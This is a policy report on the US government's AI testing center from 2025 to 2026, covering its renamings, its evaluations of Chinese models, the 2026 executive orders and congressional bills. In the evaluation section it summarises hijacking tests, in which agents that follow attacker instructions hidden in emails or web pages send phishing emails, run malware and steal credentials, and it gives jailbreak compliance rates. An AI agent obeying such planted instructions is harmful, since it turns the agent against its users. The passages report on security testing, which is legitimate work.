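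Lutnick had given the institute some reason for hope. At his confirmation hearing, he praised NIST's scientists and its AI work, according to Fortune (2025).

### The old mission and the new one

Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, published a strategic vision for AISI in May 2024. Its two principles were that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The table compares that vision with Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025.

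| | AISI, May 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Reduce AI's risks so that society can enjoy its benefits | "Evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure |
| Risks to test for | "Potential and emerging risks" | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyber, biological and chemical ones |
| AI developers | Close cooperation with industry | Voluntary agreements; industry's primary point of contact for testing |
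| Guidance | How to evaluate models and reduce their risks | How to measure and improve security; help with voluntary standards |
| Foreign models | No mention | Capabilities, adoption, security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence |
| International work | A scientific network of safety institutes | Resisting burdensome foreign regulation; American dominance of AI standards |
| Partners | Industry, academia, civil society and allied institutes | Industry and federal agencies, including defense and intelligence |

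Neither voluntary agreements nor the role of industry's point of contact was new in 2025, since AISI already had both under Biden.

The work on foreign models was the largest addition. Parts of it, such as tracking the adoption of those models and the state of international competition, are closer to economic intelligence than to safety testing.

In Lutnick's statement, "safety" appears only in the institute's old name. He also left out the authentication of AI-generated content, which was part of the institute's job when the department announced it in 2023, and did not mention academia or civil society. These omissions changed the center's model testing less than they might suggest, since AISI hadn't tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet for bias or disinformation.

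The change from "potential and emerging" to "demonstrable" risks could matter more. Some dangers that worry AI researchers, such as a model escaping human control, are hard to demonstrate before they happen. An official who read the new wording strictly could tell staff to stop looking for them. But Lutnick introduced his three examples with "such as", so a director could still test for other risks.

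The Trump administration was not alone in moving from safety toward security. Four months earlier, Britain had renamed its own body the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or disinformation, as Fortune reported.

Lutnick could make all these changes without a vote in Congress. Carvao (2025) called his language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick promised both that national security standards would no longer limit innovators and that the center would hold AI systems to those standards.

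### What the AI Action Plan gave the center to do

Seven weeks later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which named CAISI in more than a dozen recommendations. The most important was that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the models' developers. The plan brought in agencies with expertise in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, a longer list than Lutnick's.

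The center was also to study Chinese models' answers to political questions and assess security flaws and possible backdoors in adversaries' AI, especially systems used in American critical infrastructure. It would also help collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects.

The plan also gave the center a part in a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency program to study interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), methods of controlling AI systems, and resistance to attack. Many researchers would call this work AI safety, but the White House justified it on military grounds, arguing that unpredictable models are hard to use where lives are at stake.

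The center also had several smaller jobs helping the rest of the government. It was to publish guidelines for agencies that wanted to run their own evaluations, hold meetings for them at least twice a year, and contribute to security standards for data centers. It was also to help American developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders.

These were recommendations, and the plan couldn't appropriate money for them. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the section on frontier models but noted that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. The center acted on parts of the plan. NIST's list of the center's work includes guidance on the statistics of model evaluations and an agreement with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI that the government is considering buying. The center's most visible response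 to the plan was a series of reports on Chinese models.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

The first, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones. Three of the American models came from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss) and one from Anthropic (Opus 4). The center used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and others were private ones that it had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

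- **Capability.** The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and cybersecurity it solved over 20% more tasks.
- **Cost.** One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.
- **Hijacking.** Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions.
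- **Jailbreaks.** With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- **Censorship.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.

In a hijacking attack, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The center ran the attacks in a simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

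Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", but the scores only partly support this. In a table in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, GPT-5 scored 73.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the best American model led by about one point. V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the table, on six of eight benchmarks. That comparison was more useful to a business that wanted to download a model and run it itself.

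The report's harshest critic was Eric Hartford, a developer who makes AI models without safeguards and so has an interest in the subject. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". He pointed out that the center had shown no backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's models, and that outsiders couldn't reproduce results from private benchmarks. He also accused the center of blurring the risk of using DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, with the risk of running a downloaded model locally, which does not.

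Hartford is right that the center's published findings report no backdoors, even though looking for them was part of its job. His point about local use doesn't apply to the hijacking result, because the malicious instructions arrive in the agent's email or documents wherever the model runs. He was wrong that the center compared DeepSeek with no other open models, since it tested gpt-oss. But with only one such model for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the security gap is particular to DeepSeek and how much is common to open-weight models.

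Developers can inflate a model's score by training it on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. Private benchmarks prevent this by keeping the questions secret, an advantage that Hartford ignored. But readers then have to trust the tester, and Lutnick's comments made that harder.

### Later reports on Chinese models

The center's next report covered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. The center judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though less capable than the leading American models. The model was more censored in Chinese than in English. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

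In April 2026 the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get a single measure from many benchmarks, the center borrowed a method from educational testing. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance. The center finds the values that best fit all the results, then puts ability on a scale where each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 12 times the odds.

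In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) objected that three benchmarks accounted for most of the gap. One was private, the center scored another differently from that benchmark's public leaderboard, and it ran V4 Pro on only part of the third and estimated the rest. The center's own figures support the objection, since V4 Pro was within six points of GPT-5.5 on a graduate-level science test and three mathematics tests. Brand and Lambert also argued that testing models with the center's simple programs understates what they can do with the better software that programmers use. The research group Epoch AI, whose index combines benchmarks in a similar way, put the gap at three to seven months.

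The center chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it is unlikely to have picked them to produce a particular outcome. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up. A lag of several months seems well supported, but the eight-month estimate depends on which tests are used.

The new result on cost was less favorable to American companies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. In July, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* found that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of an Anthropic model only about four months older. Any political pressure on staff not to publish good news about Chinese models didn't stop the center from publishing these two reports.

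### A new label or a narrower job?

Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned for the institute, described the renaming in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao saw a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation".

MacKenzie's reading fits the technical work better. Six weeks after the renaming, the center's staff were attacking ChatGPT Agent much as they had attacked Claude the year before, and the UK institute took part again. The hijacking tests in the DeepSeek report also followed the center's earlier research on how to run such tests, which NIST describes as part of the same effort. Lutnick probably made this continuity easier by removing a name that many Republicans associated with Biden.

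Carvao's reading fits the center's choice of subjects. The center is small, and staff who spend weeks measuring Chinese models' prices, downloads and political answers have less time for other work. The new mission also gives them little basis for studying harms that don't threaten national security, such as AI systems treating job applicants unfairly. AISI had done little of this in its model tests, so the narrower mission prevented possible future work more than it ended existing work.

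## What happened to the center in 2026?

The center kept testing AI models in 2026, but it published far less and had little influence over the government's biggest decisions about those models. Three people led it between April and July. In June, administration officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments. By autumn it had a new name, and the White House was bringing its senior staff under closer supervision. The administration made these changes without needing a vote in Congress.

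### Three heads in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director in April, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. That is plausible, because earlier in the year the administration had labeled the company a supply chain risk in a dispute over the military's use of its technology. Burns might also have had a conflict of interest in testing his former employer's models. But a past job with an AI developer was evidently not disqualifying in itself, since Paul Christiano, who had once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still the center's head of AI safety that summer.

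Chris Fall took over the same month. He had been advising the deputy secretary of commerce and had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that he had resigned after three months. A department official said the appointment had always been interim. This may be true, since the department had to replace Burns quickly, but the official said so only after Fall had resigned.

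Arvind Raman, NIST's director, became the center's acting head. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, and NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as its director two weeks earlier. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent head for the center within weeks, but in November Raman was still doing both jobs.

### The missing web page

The center announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson said the renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were still memoranda of understanding. Those two companies therefore still seem to lack the statutory protections of a CRADA.

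Later in May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements, without explanation. The agreements probably survived, since two people familiar with the center's role told Transformer that the center was still testing frontier models. The White House was drafting an executive order on the same subject at the time, and officials may not have wanted the agreements on the department's website before the order was ready.

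### Which agencies the June order put in charge

President Trump signed that order on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting leading AI executives.

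Under the order, developers can volunteer their most advanced models for government review for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order gave the lead to the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their heads were to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers. The order also called for a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, as ANSI's *White House Issues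 Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) explains.

Formally, this was compatible with the center's role of leading unclassified evaluations. But the center had been measuring models' hacking ability since 2024, and much of that work was now also assigned elsewhere. The signed order also involves NIST less directly than the May draft did. The draft had the lead agencies consulting NIST's director, while the signed order routes the consultation through the commerce secretary.

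### The halt to publication

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's story, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the White House national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The center could still evaluate models and work with other agencies.

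The Journal connected the pause with growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some administration officials disagreed with the new arrangement because they thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

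The security concern is reasonable, because a detailed description of how a model found a software flaw could help an attacker find the same flaw. But it is a better reason to leave out such details than to withhold whole reports. In 2024 the center published its scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a general account of its methods, which gave customers and researchers useful information at little risk.

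The halt also had at least one exception. On 17 July NIST released the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model. The center reported that the model's safeguards let users get help developing cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models did. If officials had simply wanted to keep information about cyber and biological risks from the public, they would have had reason to withhold this report too. They may have treated Chinese models differently, or approved reports one at a time.

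The halt seems to have continued after the assessment, which was still the news item on the center's page in late November. The Associated Press wrote that month that the center had stopped publishing its research. Some of the center's work did reach the public in October, when Scale AI published their joint chemistry test, DualChem.

### Questions from Congress

Senator Ted Budd was one of the first members of Congress to object. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), a 30 June press release from his office, contains his letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" and work alongside the NSA, whose expertise he praised, but he did not ask them to change the executive order.

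The center belongs to the Commerce Department, so questions about its publications would usually go to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Budd's choice of recipients indicates that he believed the decision lay with the White House.

In August, Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports, according to the AP story on ABC News. OpenAI had by then urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. The AP did not describe any answer from the administration, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the center that an AP reporter sent in the autumn.

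### The restrictions on Anthropic's models

Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organizations, which used it to look for security flaws. In the second week of June it released a public version with more safeguards. Within days the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. On 13 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic said it would disable both models for all customers.

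The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle for influence around the president. The people involved included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick appears to have had less influence.

The center had a technical role. Its staff seem to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. But Politico's list of the officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos did not include Fall, though it did include Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

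Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by 1 July the department had allowed both models to return. The center also played only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Transformer concluded that the center's evaluations had little influence on what happened. Its account relies partly on unnamed sources, and the center's findings could have influenced officials in private. But the published evidence supports that conclusion. The documents that Anthropic and OpenAI released with these models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the center. A year earlier, OpenAI had publicly credited the center with finding a way to take over ChatGPT Agent, so companies do sometimes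 report its discoveries.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

The administration finalized the voluntary testing framework in August but, according to CBS News, had not published it by 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The National Cyber Director's office nevertheless declined to hand over key documents, The Information reported in early November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

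The secrecy makes it hard to tell what the center does under the framework. Over the summer, Transformer cited reports that the center's role would be "crucial", and Reuters wrote in October that it had a role in testing models before deployment. Either description could fit an office that runs most of the tests or one that lends a few specialists to the NSA. Developers that have joined the framework presumably know which is closer, but outside researchers and most customers don't.

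In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked leading AI companies to do "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary safety pact. The center would be an obvious choice to check whether the companies keep their promises, but as of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

### The second renaming

The order behind the center's new name, CAISSI, was Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which Trump signed on 29 September, according to NASA's updated version of Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). By the next afternoon, NIST had retitled its general AI page, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*.

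The center itself had been renamed by 12 October, when Reuters called it CAISSI. Lutnick had introduced the previous name with a statement that set out a new mission. The department does not appear to have issued a similar statement this time, which makes sense if officials saw the new name as part of a government-wide change in vocabulary.

The center's mission did not change in any important way in 2026, since its page still lists the functions that Lutnick assigned in 2025. Its position in the government did change, but the list omits the year's developments, including the June order and the testing framework.

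### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three unnamed senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarizes the story.

The two sides gave different accounts of how this happened. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to manage the center jointly with him. Each account makes the side that gave it look good, but in both, the White House's involvement began well before October. Lutnick's invitation would date from about April, when the White House removed Burns.

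On 8 November the AP described a looser arrangement, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. They said the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices, which the story did not name. This may be a first step in the plan The Information described, or what remained of it after a month of negotiation.

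Critics told the AP that the administration might be politicizing decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, said she hoped that "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would make such policy. Supporters of the change said working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

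Events in June support both arguments to some extent. Supporters can point to the decision on Anthropic's models, in which the center had relevant expertise but little say. If its leaders had worked alongside the officials who made that decision, they would have had a better chance of explaining their results in time. Critics can cite the role of Cairncross, who helped stop the center's reports and would now supervise some of its senior staff. There is no evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but with so few reports published, an outsider would be unlikely to notice if someone did.

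I find the critics' case somewhat stronger, because the White House could have invited the center's experts to its meetings without also supervising them. The center is also small, so losing three senior people to another building could slow its testing.

### Where the center officially sits

Official documents place the center within NIST, as FedScoop reported, although the AP called it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". The title page of CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) lists the center under NIST, and the center's current page, which uses its new name, is on NIST's website. The AP also reported that the center's acting director is the head of its "parent institute", which is consistent with this. "Independent" is misleading in any case, because the center has no legal protection from instructions by the commerce secretary or the White House.

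The center's formal position therefore hasn't changed, even if its staff now answer to someone else in practice. The NIST page lists the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios runs, among the bodies the center coordinates with, alongside the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It does not describe that office as the center's supervisor.

The White House officials in charge of AI policy were changing too. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, to coordinate the government's work on the technology. By early December Wiles was no longer chief of staff. She had spent eight months managing agencies' work on AI, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. Informal reporting arrangements depend heavily on the people who made them, so the center's staff could again end up answering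 to different officials without any public announcement.

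## What would the 2026 bills for a non-regulatory center do?

Members of Congress introduced two bills in 2026 that would establish the center in law but give it no power to regulate AI companies. The Senate's S. 3952, a longer version of the bill that failed in 2024, would have the center mostly write guidance. The House's H.R. 9363 would require the center to test AI models and give its director a place in White House discussions of AI policy. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously in June, but neither bill had become law by early December.

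### The Senate bill

Todd Young and Maria Cantwell kept much of their 2024 text in the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would add a section 22B to NIST's founding law and give NIST 90 days to set up the center, as the Commerce Committee's 2024 version would have done. It has the same four original sponsors as the 2024 bill, and the Senate referred it to the committee on 26 February.

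The office would be called the Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation. Its mission would be to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices for the robust assessment" of AI systems. The only addition to the 2024 mission is that these practices may inform the work of standards organizations.

The list of functions has grown from seven in 2024 to 17, and the first seven are close to the originals. Two of the additions, helping agencies evaluate AI for themselves and holding meetings for them twice a year, match jobs that President Trump's AI Action Plan gave the center in 2025. Others concern security. For example, the center would examine safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and supply a toolkit for recovering from cyber incidents that involve AI.

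Several additions have little to do with testing models. The center would keep a list of occupations that most need AI training, study weak points in the computer chip supply, and look for ways to use AI against fraud. An office with about $10 million a year would struggle to do all of this well, and section 22B authorizes no money. The director would have to choose among the 17 functions, and the bill does not make model testing a priority.

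The center would still have to assess AI systems in some form, because the bill lists functions it "shall carry out". But it could use "publicly available or voluntarily provided information", and the bill sets no minimum number of tests. A director could probably comply by reviewing what developers publish about their own models.

The bill's more detailed instructions on testing are for a separate program, which NIST and the Energy Department would run together for seven years. The two agencies would give priority to dangers such as AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks on their own, and could use classified facilities at the national laboratories. They would also have to consider how their tests apply to models trained on biological sequences, which might help someone design a pathogen. Companies could volunteer foundation models for testing, or robots and AI agents that use them.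 As in 2024, the bill doesn't guarantee the center a role in the program.

The sponsors also kept the 2024 secrecy rules, under which only the company and the center could see material the company marked as confidential. These rules would cause more trouble now than in 2024, because the center could not share that material with the National Security Agency and the other agencies that now lead the government's review of advanced models. Nobody seems to have corrected the wording that shuts the Energy Department out of confidential material in its own joint program.

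A consortium of companies, researchers, federal laboratories and civil society groups would support the center. NIST's director would have to consult the consortium at least quarterly and report to Congress each year on what its members had contributed. The report would not have to cover the center's tests or spending.

Another provision would bar companies under the control or influence of certain foreign governments, including China's, from using the center's resources. The definition of foreign control or influence depends on whether the government could use it to gain access to classified information or disrupt classified contracts. This test suits poorly a Chinese AI developer with no access to classified US information, so NIST would have to work out how to apply it. The ban would not stop the center from evaluating Chinese open-weight models.

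S. 3952 gives NIST's director no new enforcement authority. It would also have the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, report on regulatory obstacles to AI innovation, taking into account the effect of voluntary standards that the federal government helped develop. That report offers something to conservatives who fear that such standards will become burdens.

The new bill keeps the audits of temporary fellows but drops Ted Cruz's 2024 directive on race, sex and equity. Omitting the directive makes the bill easier for Democrats to support but gives Cruz less reason to support it.

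Senator Young's office (2026) released endorsements of the bill, including one from Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group. He praised the bill for setting up a consortium "around AI safety best practices", though the word "safety" doesn't appear in section 22B.

### The House bill as introduced

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363) deals almost entirely with the center. Jay Obernolte introduced it on 18 June 2026, and it has four cosponsors: Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and three Republicans, including Brian Babin, who chairs the House science committee. The bill would add a section 5304 to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The commerce secretary would have 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST and three months to appoint its director.

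The most important change from Obernolte's 2024 bill is that the center would have to test models. The earlier bill allowed evaluations, but under H.R. 9363 the director "shall" conduct them, on advanced systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries. The director would also have to:

- evaluate and improve defenses against threats such as jailbreaks, tampering and the theft of a model;
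- set up a process for voluntary agreements, under which the center would evaluate systems for risks to national or economic security;
- help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, publish them, and assess whether developers adopt them;
- compare the progress of American AI with that of foreign adversaries.

This duty to test is firmer than anything in S. 3952, but the bill doesn't say how often or how thoroughly the center must test. It also gives the director 180 days to define a "covered frontier system", the kind of system the main duties concern, and a director who wanted to test very little could define it narrowly.

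The voluntary agreements would cover classified and unclassified evaluations. This would give the center a clearer basis for classified work, which other agencies now dominate. Outside evaluators could also sign them, because the bill covers organizations able to "develop or evaluate" advanced systems.

### A place in White House discussions

H.R. 9363 would require the White House to include the center's director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy. The director could also send assessments and recommendations directly to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

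The draft is dated 16 June, days after the decision to restrict Anthropic's models, in which the center apparently had little say. If the draft had been law by then, the center's director would have had the right to attend formal meetings on the subject. That right might not have helped much, because no statute can require a president to listen to a particular adviser.

The bill also wouldn't settle whom the center answers to. The secretary would appoint the director, but the bill wouldn't stop White House officials from informally supervising the center's staff, as they reportedly began doing in the autumn.

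### Publication

The director "may" publish any evaluation, as he or she considers appropriate. This clause would authorize the director to release a report but not require it. The director's superiors could presumably still order a halt like the one in June, since the clause doesn't protect the director from their instructions.

The clause may also conflict with the bill's confidentiality rule. Information that a developer provides would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the center could not publish it without the developer's consent. The center produces the test scores itself, but only because the developer gave it a model to test. A cautious director would probably ask permission before publishing anything about an unreleased model. Reports on Chinese open-weight models would not raise this problem.

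The House rule, like the one in Obernolte's 2024 bill, would bar any government from using a developer's information to regulate the related activity. Federal agencies could still see the information, which makes the rule more practical than the Senate's for an office that works with the intelligence agencies.

H.R. 9363 also omits the word "safety." It lacks a safeguard from 2024 as well, a confidential and anonymous way for staff and others to report breaches of scientific integrity. That channel would have been more useful after the events of June than when Obernolte first proposed it.

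### Staff, location and expiry

The secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual federal rules and pay each of them as much as the vice president's salary. AI companies pay far more than the government for the same skills, so this authority could affect the quality of the center's tests as much as any of its listed duties. The 15-person cap is badly placed because it applies to appointments under the whole subsection, which also covers the center's ordinary employees. Read literally, it might limit all new hiring under the bill to 15 people, though the committee treated it as a limit on the experts.

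Under another optional provision, the secretary may study whether to move the center to another Commerce Department agency or make it a separate agency, and may recommend new powers or funding. Congress would receive any such study within 30 days. The provision suggests that the sponsors weren't sure NIST was the right place for the center. However, the secretary can already order this study without a new law.

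The director would have no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The bill would authorize $20 million a year, about twice what the center receives now, and the section would expire five years after enactment. After that, NIST could keep the center going under its general powers, as it does today, but no law would require it to.

### What the committee's substitute changed

Obernolte offered a complete new text at the markup, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The committee's record describes its changes as "conforming and technical", but some of them are substantive.

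The substitute replaces "covered frontier system" with "covered artificial intelligence system", which the director would define based on capabilities "with national or economic security implications". A small model that designs proteins might meet this definition even if it is far from the frontier of general-purpose AI. The director would have to coordinate the definition with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. This might improve the definition, but it would also give officials outside the center more influence over what it tests.

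A new clause on "integrity" would require the center's publications to go through the internal review that NIST's laboratories use, where the director finds this "practicable and appropriate". The review could catch errors. It could also help the center resist political editing, because an official who wanted to change a finding would have to do so after NIST scientists had approved it. It would not stop officials from refusing to release a report. Review also takes time, which is a problem when a developer may release another model within weeks. Because the director could depart from the procedure, the clause would cause less delay but also give less protection.

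The substitute drops the duty to publish standards and guidelines, although the center would still help NIST's laboratories develop them. It also drops a requirement to consult AI developers before publishing such documents. The director would instead seek advice from a broader range of private organizations, including small businesses, academics and nonprofits. Critics who worried about large companies writing their own rules should prefer this version. Companies from foreign adversaries could no longer sign testing agreements, but the center would still evaluate their systems.

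Obernolte also removed three clauses on how to interpret the bill. One confirmed that the bill gave no agency any new regulatory authority, which was fairly clear anyway. Another preserved companies' existing duties to report information to federal, state and local agencies. Without that clause, a developer might argue that a regulator can't use information the developer has also given to the center. A court might well reject that argument, but the bill as introduced would have prevented it.

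The substitute did not fix two drafting errors. It assigns the work to an "Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Innovation", but the official's title ends in "Technology". It also adds an entry to the 2020 act's table of contents that lists the office as the "Center for AI Standards and Innovation", the name the bill was meant to replace.

### The markup of 25 June

The committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to none, according to the House Science Committee's record of the meeting. It adopted the substitute by voice vote, along with three Democratic amendments:

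- Bill Foster of Illinois added the development of standards for AI agents.
- Foushee added research on explaining and interpreting what AI systems do.
- George Whitesides of California gave the center the job of assessing trends in "autonomous artificial intelligence research and development", meaning AI systems that do AI research themselves.

Whitesides's amendment is the most notable because it concerns AI systems improving their successors with little human involvement, a danger that many researchers would classify as AI safety rather than security. If this happens, the government may have less time to notice a new capability and prepare for it. The amendment would give the center a statutory reason to watch for this danger even if a future director read "national security" narrowly.

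Members withdrew four other amendments. Foushee had proposed assessments of AI's safety for children, and Zoe Lofgren had a proposal on funding. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, withdrew his own amendments to raise the authorization to $100 million and to let the center hire as many experts as it needed. Roll Call reported that he told the committee nobody yet knew the right figures, and that they would have a better idea "when we finally get this bill ready for some floor action".

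The committee approved nine other bills that day. One of them, H.R. 9333, would have NIST run a voluntary program for reporting flaws in AI systems and keep a national database of those flaws. The center finds such flaws in its own tests, so NIST would have to decide how to coordinate the program with the center's work.

### The bills compared

The last column shows the substitute before the committee added the three Democratic amendments.

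| | S. 3952 | H.R. 9363 as introduced | H.R. 9363, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Security and Innovation | Same |
| Place in law | NIST's founding law, section 22B | National AI Initiative Act of 2020, section 5304 | Same |
| Deadline to establish it | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Testing by the center | Must assess AI systems, but public information may be enough | Must evaluate American and adversaries' frontier systems | Must evaluate systems with security implications |
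| Companies' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, and closed to companies in adversary countries |
| Publishing evaluations | No specific provision | Optional | Optional, with NIST's internal review where practicable |
| Companies' confidential information | Only the company and the center may see it | No publication without consent; no use in regulation | Same |
| Place in White House processes | None | Yes | Yes |
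| Money authorized for it | No stated sum | $20 million a year | $20 million a year |
| New regulatory power | None | None | None |
| Expiry | None for the center; seven years for the separate testing program | Five years | Five years |

Both bills order the government to "establish" a center without mentioning the existing one, so the Commerce Department would have to decide how to bring that center's staff and agreements under the new law. Both would also replace the name CAISI with one set by statute, which an executive order couldn't change.

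Ted Lieu, who cosponsored the 2024 House bill, has also included a title on the center in his American Leadership in AI Act. This gives the center another possible route into law, but its prospects have depended mainly on the two bills that cover it in detail.

### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

A committee had approved H.R. 9363, but the full House had not voted on it. None of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). S. 3952 was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in late August, with no vote scheduled, according to Modern Action, a website that tracks bills.

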